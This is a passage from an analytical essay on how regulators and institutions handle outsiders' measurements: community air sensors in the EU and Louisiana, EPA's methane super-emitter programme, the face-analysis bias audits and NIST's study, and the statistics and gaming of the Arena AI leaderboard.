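EPA's test criteria are still much looser than the EU's requirements. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, an RMSE of 7 µg/m³ corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±14. For daily PM2.5 averages near 25 µg/m³, the EU directive allows about ±6 for fixed measurements and ±9 for indicative ones. A sensor could therefore pass EPA's test and fall well short of the EU's requirement for indicative measurements.

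The targets are also voluntary. EPA does not certify sensors that meet them, and meeting them does not qualify a sensor's readings for use in decisions about the national standard. EPA intends these sensors for tasks such as finding local hot spots, choosing a site for an official monitor and teaching people about air pollution. Neither the EU's tiers nor EPA's targets prevent anyone from publishing inaccurate readings.

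### Louisiana's restriction

Louisiana's industrial corridor along the Mississippi has one of the densest collections of chemical plants in the United States. *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (Alexander, 2026) found that the state's monitors are often miles from the biggest polluters. In 2023, researchers from Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through the area and found that in some places cancer risks from toxic emissions were far above the EPA's figures.

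Meanwhile, residents were getting money to take their own measurements. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 set aside over $100 million for air monitoring, which made community monitoring a more pressing issue in Louisiana, according to *Louisiana Enacts Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act*, a summary by the law firm Liskow. Governor Jeff Landry signed the Louisiana act in May 2024.

The Louisiana law applies to community monitoring programmes, which the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 181 (SB 503)* (2024) describes as systems by which "entities" collect emissions data or record concentrations of pollutants. The definition excludes "reporting entities", so the restriction applies to outsiders. Its central requirement is that a programme monitoring common pollutants such as PM2.5 in order to allege a violation of air pollution law must use the standards in 40 CFR Parts 50 and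 58, as Counsel Stack's *Louisiana Statutes* (2024) sets out. Those federal rules cover the national standards and the official monitoring network, with its filters and approved monitors. Under a separate provision, groups monitoring toxic pollutants also need methods that EPA has approved. Other sections deal with how groups collect and communicate data, and one prohibits certain uses of it.

An approved PM2.5 monitor typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a PurpleAir costs about $250. The act sets no penalty of its own, but it is part of Louisiana's environmental code, which has general penalties of up to $32,500 for each day of a violation, plus up to $1 million if the violation is intentional.

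Even a group that follows all the rules can't require the state to act on its findings. Under *La. Stat. tit. 30 § 2383.8* (2024), the environment department "may" use community data on toxic pollutants to review compliance. If the data show a breach, the department "may consider" steps such as identifying the source.

Supporters of the act present it as a guarantee of quality. Its stated purpose, in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 30:2381.2* (2024), is to give the public "access to accurate air quality information". Their argument has some merit, since raw PurpleAir readings are usually too high and a company accused on the basis of one has a fair complaint.

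But approval does not reliably indicate accuracy. The Teledyne T640 was approved throughout the years it read too high. A group could have met the act's equipment standard while using the T640's inflated readings to accuse a factory, but not with readings from a carefully corrected PurpleAir. If accuracy were the only concern, the rule could have required groups to provide evidence of each instrument's error or to publish it with their results.

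Another difficulty with the purpose test is that two people can publish the same measurement and face different legal risks. Suppose two neighbours with the same sensor both post a reading of 60 µg/m³. One writes that people with asthma should stay indoors, and the other writes that the plant across the road is breaking the law. Only the second neighbour risks a penalty, although the quality of the measurement is the same in both cases.

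Community groups sued over this in federal court in May 2025. They argued that the act violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government, and that the threat of fines had kept them from sharing results. Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, replied that she did not see how regulating monitoring programmes violated anyone's constitutional rights. The state's best argument is that it may set standards for evidence in its own enforcement proceedings, as every legal system does. That argument doesn't easily cover a social media post, because nobody is asking a court or an agency to accept the reading as proof.

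The act also fits awkwardly with federal practice. Since 1997, EPA's rules have allowed "any credible evidence" to help prove a violation of the Clean Air Act, whether or not it came from the official test method. The opposing side can challenge the evidence, and a judge decides how much weight to give it. AAPS, a citizen science association, objects to the act on legal and policy grounds in its *Position statement on Louisiana Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act* (2024), and recommends that agencies, universities and community organisations produce the data in partnership.

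Louisiana's legislature still lists the act among the state's statutes. Alexander and Racino (2026) report in *America’s air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* that industry groups have been trying to restrict community sensors in several states. In October 2026, an Ohio county court struck down parts of a state budget that had limited the use of community-collected air data, according to Case Western Reserve University (2026), whose law clinic worked on the case. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Louisiana.

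### A duty to respond to methane alarms

Methane is invisible, and a large leak at a remote well can go on for weeks before anyone visits. Satellites and aircraft can now detect such leaks without entering the site. In March 2024 the EPA created a programme to use these detections, as part of wider rules for the oil and gas industry.

The programme covers "super-emitter events", releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane per hour at or near an oil or gas facility. This threshold is a trigger, a stated condition that obliges or permits a regulator to act.

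The rule, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025) reprints, requires separate approvals for the technology and the organisation before anyone can report a release. EPA must have approved the measuring method, which has to use satellites, aircraft or mobile platforms on the ground. The organisation must show how it checks its data, confirms the location of a leak and identifies the operator. It also needs a quality management plan and must keep records of all its surveys. The operator of a site cannot be the notifier for that site.

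A certified notifier has 15 days from detection to send EPA a report. The report must include coordinates, an image or similar documentation, and the estimated emission rate with its uncertainty. EPA checks the report for completeness and accuracy. Unless it finds something inaccurate "to a reasonable degree of certainty", it publishes the report without naming the operator and sends the operator a copy.

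This bar is intentionally low. Suppose an aircraft estimates a release at 110 kg per hour, with a standard error of 40. If the errors are normal and nothing else is known about the site, the chance that the true rate exceeds the threshold of 100 kg per hour is only about 60%. EPA does not measure the release again, and the report would still qualify because the rule applies the threshold to the estimate rather than to the bottom of its range.

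The company must start investigating within five days of hearing from EPA, and finish and report its findings within 15. It may review maintenance records, flare data and earlier leak surveys, and screen the whole site with an infrared camera or another approved method. If the leak comes from components that the rules cover, the company must repair it. Large releases that are a normal part of operations don't carry the same duty. Harvard EELP's *Super Emitter Program* explains that EPA relied on one section of the Clean Air Act for the duty to investigate and on another for the duty to fix equipment failures.

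The process is slow even when it runs on schedule. If an aircraft finds a leak on 1 June, the notifier can wait until 16 June to report it. The rule sets no deadline for EPA's review, but if the review takes five days, the company's findings would be due on 6 July. By then, a leak of 100 kg per hour would have released 84 tonnes.

The rule also covers mistaken notices. A company with no facility within 50 metres of the coordinates can say so and has nothing more to do. A company that finds no source must certify that it made all the applicable checks, and a knowingly false statement can lead to a fine or prison. EPA can remove a notifier that persistently submits data with significant errors or trespasses to get the data. A company can petition for a notifier's removal after receiving more than three faulty notices from it about the same facility. But failing to find a leak does not by itself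 prove the notice wrong, since many releases stop before anyone arrives.

Oil and gas companies objected that EPA was handing a government job to private parties, some of them campaigners, and that a mistaken report could damage a company's reputation. The final rule had already partly addressed these concerns. Under EPA's earlier proposal, notifiers would have sent reports straight to companies, but the final rule sends the reports to EPA first and keeps the operator's name off the first public notice. If the company misses its deadline, however, EPA intends to publish the name of the operator it reasonably believes is responsible.

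In October 2024, five months after the programme's rules took effect, no third party had applied to become a notifier, according to a presentation by EPA's Karen Marsh (Marsh (2024), in *EPA’s Super Emitter Program*). In July 2025 EPA issued a rule that postponed further implementation until 22 January 2027 (EPA, *Methane Super Emitter Program*). Environmental groups challenged the postponements in that rule, and at a hearing in October 2026 federal appeal judges sounded doubtful about EPA's conduct, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

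EPA proposed later the same month to abolish the programme altogether. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns, questions whether the programme is necessary and argues that other practices already give operators timely information about large leaks. *‘And Not Much More’*, by the watchdog group Fieldnotes, describes the wider rewriting of the methane rules as an effort by companies and the administration to keep the appearance of regulation while removing the parts that make it effective.

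EPA is right that operators can get information in other ways, but information alone often produces no response. The UN Environment Programme sends satellite alerts about large methane plumes to governments and companies worldwide, which have no duty to answer. It reported a response rate of about 1% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. American operators might respond more often, and many run their own surveys. Still, judging by these rates, the obligation to reply seems to have been the valuable part of EPA's programme.

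The public has until 18 December 2026 to comment on the proposal, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026). The current postponement ends five weeks later. If EPA has neither finished the repeal nor extended the postponement by then, the programme is due to resume.

### True and false alarms

The three regimes differ most in what happens after an outsider reports a problem. The last row of the table describes the methane programme as EPA designed it, though the programme is suspended.

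| Regime | If the alarm is true | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | An authority can adopt the data if they meet a tier, or measure at the site itself, but need not answer the outsider | The authority can disregard the data or find the error with a better measurement |
| Louisiana act | The group may not use the data to allege a violation unless it used approved methods, and the state need not act even then | The equipment rule blocks some false accusations, and the group may face a fine if it makes one with unapproved equipment |
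| Methane programme | The company must investigate and report, and must repair leaks that the rules cover | The company bears the cost of an investigation, and a notifier that errs repeatedly can lose its certification |

Louisiana's rule blocks true alarms along with false ones because it applies before anyone has checked them. If community groups raise 100 alarms with unapproved sensors and 70 are right, the rule stops those 70 as well as the 30 false ones. A group can also be fined for a correct accusation based on an unapproved sensor, while a group that wrongly accuses a plant using an approved monitor has met the equipment rule.

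The EU is less likely to act on a bad reading, because an authority has to accept a sensor's data before they can have any legal consequence. It can also miss real breaches for the same reason. An authority that doesn't want to find a breach has little reason to use a neighbourhood's data, and even a willing one is slow to act when the confirmatory measurement lasts a year.

Under the methane programme, a false alarm takes up some of a company's staff time and perhaps requires a site visit, while a missed leak can release dozens of tonnes of gas. It therefore makes sense to investigate reports that have only a moderate chance of being right. Fining a company on the same evidence would make much less sense, and the rule doesn't do so. The outsider's measurement starts an investigation, and any duty to repair depends on what the investigation finds.

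## Face analysis: an academic finding, a company's objection and a government test

In 2018, two academics reported that commercial software often mistook darker-skinned women for men. No law required companies to respond, but three improved their products, and Amazon disputed the results of a second round of tests. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, published a far larger study of a related technology. The error rates in these studies describe software from 2017 to 2019 and don't show how accurate current products are.

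Face detection finds where a face is in a photo. Gender classification labels the face male or female. Face recognition estimates whether two photos show the same person. It can check one face against another, as when a phone unlocks, or search a database for a match, as police do with a suspect's photo. Much of the dispute was about whether errors in gender classification are evidence of errors in recognition.

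### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, told Congress that she began studying face analysis after face software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). NIST had published a test of gender classification in 2015 that covered ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. Researchers' photo sets had a similar gap. Only 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government set, were darker-skinned women.

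For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they had many women in parliament and, between them, skin tones towards both ends of the range. The portraits were easy for software to analyse because most of the politicians faced the camera in steady light.

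A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They classified faces by skin type rather than race because people who identify as Black have many skin tones, and because racial categories differ between countries. They used two gender labels, as the products did, and assigned them based on names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the finished set.

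In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

| System | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
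| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so the standard error on IBM's 34.7% is about 3 percentage points.

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the photos. If IBM's software had kept the same error rate for each group but been tested on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%. A company could have honestly reported that lower figure without noticing that its software made more errors on some groups than others.

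Poor photos were another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were of similar quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The three products still misclassified between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's made no errors on anyone else. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the result does not isolate skin colour as the cause either. The researchers noted that face shape or ways of presenting gender might vary with skin type, and that the companies' training data might have lacked examples of those variations.

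### The follow-up audit

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, before publishing it. All three released new versions within about seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

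They also tested two products for the first time. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from a smaller company, Kairos, misclassified 22.5%. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

The researchers had not given their photo set to any company, so the second round was close to a held-out test. But the portraits came from public websites, and the first paper explained how to assemble them, so some of the improvement may have been specific to these photos. The error rates also left out faces that the software failed to detect, which would hide part of the problem if detection failed more often for darker faces.

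IBM had meanwhile run its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, far below the 16.97% in the follow-up. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cited the difference as a reason to doubt the academic work, though it wrongly attributed the 16.97% to the first study. Much of the difference probably arose because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the researchers counted every answer.

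Suppose the software labels 1,000 photos and gets 170 wrong. It reports at least 99% confidence for 600 of them, and 21 of those are wrong. IBM's method counts only those 600, so it gives an error rate of 3.5%. The other 400 photos contain 149 mistakes. Leaving them out is reasonable if customers discard low-confidence answers, but misleading if they don't.

### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, answered the follow-up in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected first that the researchers had tested the wrong function. Rekognition offers both facial analysis, which includes gender classification, and facial recognition. Wood wrote that the two use different technology and training data. The researchers aimed to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products"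 but tested only gender classification.

This objection is about the target quantity, or what the test was meant to measure. It gives no reason to doubt the 31.4% as an error rate for gender classification, but Amazon was right that the figure isn't the chance that police software will confuse one woman with another. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves written that more work was needed to see whether the gaps persisted in identification and verification.

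Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports her arguments that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, that failure to detect darker faces was already a known problem, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. An earlier article, MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, had suggested that similar biases probably affected other tasks. These are good reasons to test recognition, but a test is still needed.

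Wood also complained that the researchers had used an outdated version, saying AWS had made significant improvements in November 2018. The researchers ran the test in August 2018, and the results came out in January 2019. This objection also concerns the target quantity, since the August figure could be correct for the version tested but wrong for the newer one. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one.

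The third complaint was about the confidence score that Rekognition attaches to each result. AWS advised police to use only face matches scoring at least 99%. Wood did not know what threshold the researchers had used and said that results were very different at the recommended level. However, the 99% advice was about matching faces, and he gave no equivalent figure for classifying gender.

The two sides disagreed about the conditions of use, which are also part of the target quantity. Amazon wanted to know how well Rekognition worked when customers followed its advice. Buolamwini pointed out that software can give a wrong result with high confidence, and that users often keep the default settings. Biometric Update also quoted a sheriff's office that used Rekognition: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it treated matches only as leads and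 that officers made the decisions. A regulator concerned with policing would need results for both the recommended settings and the ones police used.

Only Wood's remaining argument challenged the finding's accuracy. AWS had tested gender classification on more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It had also failed to reproduce the researchers' results. With 1,000 women in a group, an error rate of 31% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so AWS's test was easily large enough to detect a gap like the one in the follow-up.

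The November update, the choice of photos or the confidence threshold could explain the conflict. Running the August and November versions on the same parliamentary portraits would have shown how much the update mattered. Wood's post gave no error rates by group, and Buolamwini objected that nobody could assess the result without knowing more about the people in the photos. The category "African American" also covers a wide range of skin tones, so a test by ethnicity could miss errors concentrated among the darkest-skinned women.

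AWS had also run a recognition test, which compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. Wood did not say how many people it had searched for. If they included 270 darker-skinned women, as in Gender Shades, zero false matches among them would still be compatible with an actual false-match rate as high as about 1.1% per search. (When no errors occur in n trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n.) He also did not report how many true matches the software missed, a number that rises with the threshold.

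A group of AI researchers disputed Amazon's response in an open letter and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. Wood said Amazon would welcome standardised tests and wanted to work with NIST. But NIST tested software that developers submitted, and Wood said Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside AWS. The government's next study did not include Rekognition.

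### NIST's study of recognition

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

The three NIST scientists measured two kinds of error. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Most systems apply one similarity threshold to everybody. If the software tends to give higher similarity scores to different people from one group, that group gets more false positives.

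False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photos, rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women's rates were usually two to five times men's. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates for African Americans and Asians were also elevated.

Suppose the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people from one group and one in 1,000 from another, a 100-fold difference. If a search works like a series of separate comparisons, searching for someone among 10,000 faces from their own group would produce an average of 0.1 false matches for the first group and 10 for the second.

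Differences in false negatives were much smaller, usually less than a factor of three, and did not follow one pattern. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshots, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the lower-quality border photos. Whether an algorithm is "less accurate" for a group therefore depends on the kind of error and the kind of photo.

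Results also varied widely between algorithms, with false negative rates ranging from below 0.5% to above 10%. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups in a few developers' database-search algorithms. They advised buyers to find out how their algorithm performs, preferably on their own images.

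The government test found that demographic differences were common in face recognition, which made the academics' broader concern much more credible. But it could not confirm that Rekognition had misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, because it measured a different task, did not test Rekognition, and recorded race or country of birth rather than skin tone. So it was not strictly a confirmatory test of Gender Shades.

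NIST also supported Amazon's first objection. Grother and colleagues wrote that the gender-classification studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people had widely cited them as evidence against face recognition. But NIST's work also shows that Amazon's advice about thresholds does not apply to every search. In some investigations, police set no threshold and the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. The differences in false positive rates then no longer matter, and the risk depends on how well an officer compares the faces. The sheriff's office that used no threshold may have searched this way.

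The argument continued after the government test. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies in the business, said the test confirmed that facial recognition worked far better across racial groups than many reports had suggested. That is a fair description of the best algorithms, but a police force using a weaker one could not rely on that claim. NIST has since renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and developers continue to submit new algorithms.

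### What companies and legislators did

The case for crediting the academics is strongest for the first three products. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and the biggest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the study had highlighted. IBM also said that its contact with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million face images, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). IBM took those images from the photo site Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

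No one knows how much the products would have improved without public criticism. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the other companies in 2017, which fits the idea that criticism sped up the other companies' repairs. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their own rate of improvement is unknown. Amazon also released its November update before the researchers published the audit that named the company.

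NIST's study was partly a response to the academic papers on gender classification, which Grother and colleagues listed among their reasons for doing it. However, NIST had been reporting demographic effects in one-to-one recognition since 2017, before Gender Shades appeared, and would probably have continued without those papers.

Some legislators acted before the government published its results. San Francisco banned city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, seven months before the NIST report. Later that month Buolamwini told a House committee that US police faced no accuracy requirements and did not report how well their systems worked. She asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption, and members had proposed one by 2020. She also cited privacy and mass surveillance, which would be concerns even if the software made no errors, so the bans and bills can't be treated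 as responses to the error rates alone.

In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. These decisions came during nationwide protests over racial injustice, about 17 months after the follow-up audit and six months after NIST's study. Campaigners could cite the research as evidence, but the timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause.

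The companies made these decisions voluntarily. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics. Without such a limit, even a hundredfold difference in false positives did not automatically require a company or police force to act.

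## Arena: correcting and gaming crowdsourced votes

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by having visitors compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. Unlike the audits of face software, it has no labels to check answers against. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Developers advertise their positions on its leaderboard, so they have a reason to look for ways to climb it.

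### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site picks the models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote.

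A simple win rate would flatter any model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank players in sports and video games. It assigns each competitor a strength, π. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, give the formula for the chance that model i beats model j:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

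Arena converts strengths into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. In terms of the ratings R, the formula becomes:

**P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))**

If one model is rated 1400 and another 1300, the first should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 64% of the votes, ignoring ties. A gap of 20 points corresponds to only 53%. Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. (Item response theory uses much the same formula, with test questions as the opponents.) Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model would leave the predictions unchanged. A rating of 1400 therefore means only that voters prefer the model to those with lower ratings, not that it is good.

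### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It added the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that produces the ratings. With length alone, the equation looks like this:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + c × (A's extra length)

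The software estimates both c and the models' strengths from the votes. It can separate the two because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. The corrected ratings show how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

Suppose model X wins 60% of its votes against model Y, a gap of about 70 points. If the regression attributes 35 of those points to X's longer answers, the corrected gap is 35 points, and X's expected share of the votes falls to 55% when both answers are the same length. When LMSYS applied this method to its real votes, the ranking changed.

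The length term resembles the humidity term in EPA's correction for PurpleAir sensors. Each removes the estimated effect of an easily measured factor that shifts the reading. But EPA fitted its equation to readings from official monitors, while Arena fits the length term to the same votes it is trying to correct. There is no reference measurement of how good an answer is, so testing Arena's equation on withheld votes would show whether it predicts votes, but not whether the corrected ranking is more accurate.

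Length and quality are related, so adjusting votes for length also removes some of the effect of quality. A long answer may be padded, or it may include a step that the short one missed. When Arena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, it similarly noted that positive answers might also tend to be better. An experiment that showed voters the same content at two lengths would measure how much length sways them, but not whether they are wrong to care about it.

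According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search tools in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently from votes on other tasks.

Some biases can be corrected without a reference. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found that these voters favoured the model on the left. An answer's position doesn't affect its quality, so removing that effect is clearly right. The same voters also favoured models from the company that had produced the earlier part of the conversation. Arena removed this effect too, though the case for doing so is weaker, since such a model might continue the conversation better.

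Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This filter can catch unusual voters but not a bias that most voters share, such as a liking for flattery.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, found that voters' standards rose over time. If voters become equally strict about all models, the ranking should barely change, because it depends on comparisons between models. But the share of "both are bad" votes could rise even if the models stayed the same.

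### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison at first took this to be the released model's rating, then added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* noting that Meta had attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users made the same mistake and soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the ranked one.

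LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that they showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also changed its rules and tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models then tracked on a separate index of AI capabilities.

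The 1417 rating may well have been accurate for the experimental model. The error was in applying it to a different model, as with OpenAI's o3 and its preview. Style control could have removed some of the advantage from length and lists, but the 2024 version had no term for emoji and so could not correct for them.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism. Most worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and others were at universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

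"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a developer could test several variants of a model under anonymous names before release and publish a score only for the one it released. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and Google had ten between January and March. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores produces an upward bias even if the variants are identical. Suppose two copies of a model have a true rating of 1200, and each measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. There are four equally likely outcomes:

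- Both scores are 1210, so the best is 1210.
- The first is 1210 and the second 1190, so the best is 1210.
- The first is 1190 and the second 1210, so the best is 1210.
- Both are 1190, so the best is 1190.

The best score averages 1205, although each individual score averages 1200. This bias grows with the number of copies, because a lucky score becomes more likely, and shrinks as each copy receives more votes, because the random errors get smaller. The next table gives the expected bias for identical variants, assuming normally distributed errors, evenly matched opponents with known ratings, and no ties. Under these assumptions, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes.

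| Identical variants tested | Bias with 1,000 votes each | Bias with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Even the largest of these would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 54%. But scores on the leaderboard are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

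The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It also said that the two Aya scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because random error is what lets a developer gain by picking the higher score.

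LMArena's better argument is that the bias shrinks as new users vote on the released model. If ten identical variants get 1,000 votes each, the winner's rating starts about 17 points too high. After 3,000 new votes, with the old ones still included, the bias is about 4 points. Rating the model only on votes cast after its selection would remove the bias.

New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. If one of 27 variants is more charming than the rest, new voters will like it too. LMArena sees this as a benefit, since the site helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if "best" means most pleasing to Arena's voters, but selecting for charm may not give a developer a more accurate or useful model.

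### Unequal access to data

Developers also receive some of the prompts and votes from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers that ran their model's public interface had an extra advantage because they could see every prompt sent to the model.

Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the models against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on the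 knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%, so the Arena data didn't improve general knowledge.

LMArena replied that an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts differ from live human votes. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data can help with Arena-like prompts, but not how many rating points it adds. LMArena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9%. But the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding these to the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, so the two sides largely agree on the total.

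The researchers also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts.

### The new rules

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" tag for models tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until enough new votes arrive.

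The policy in force in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the problem with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. The version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for public models, but the later version omits this permission.

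Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues also proposed a limit, such as three variants at a time, but Arena's policy sets no number. Outsiders can check the public ranking software and recalculate ratings from the votes Arena releases, but they can't calculate the selection bias for a particular model without knowing how many variants its developer tried.

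According to Arena's account of its ranking method, it now also shows each model's rank spread, the range of ranks compatible with the statistical uncertainty. This makes it harder to present a two-point lead as a victory, but the range covers only random error, not tuning or selection.

### Preference, risk and money

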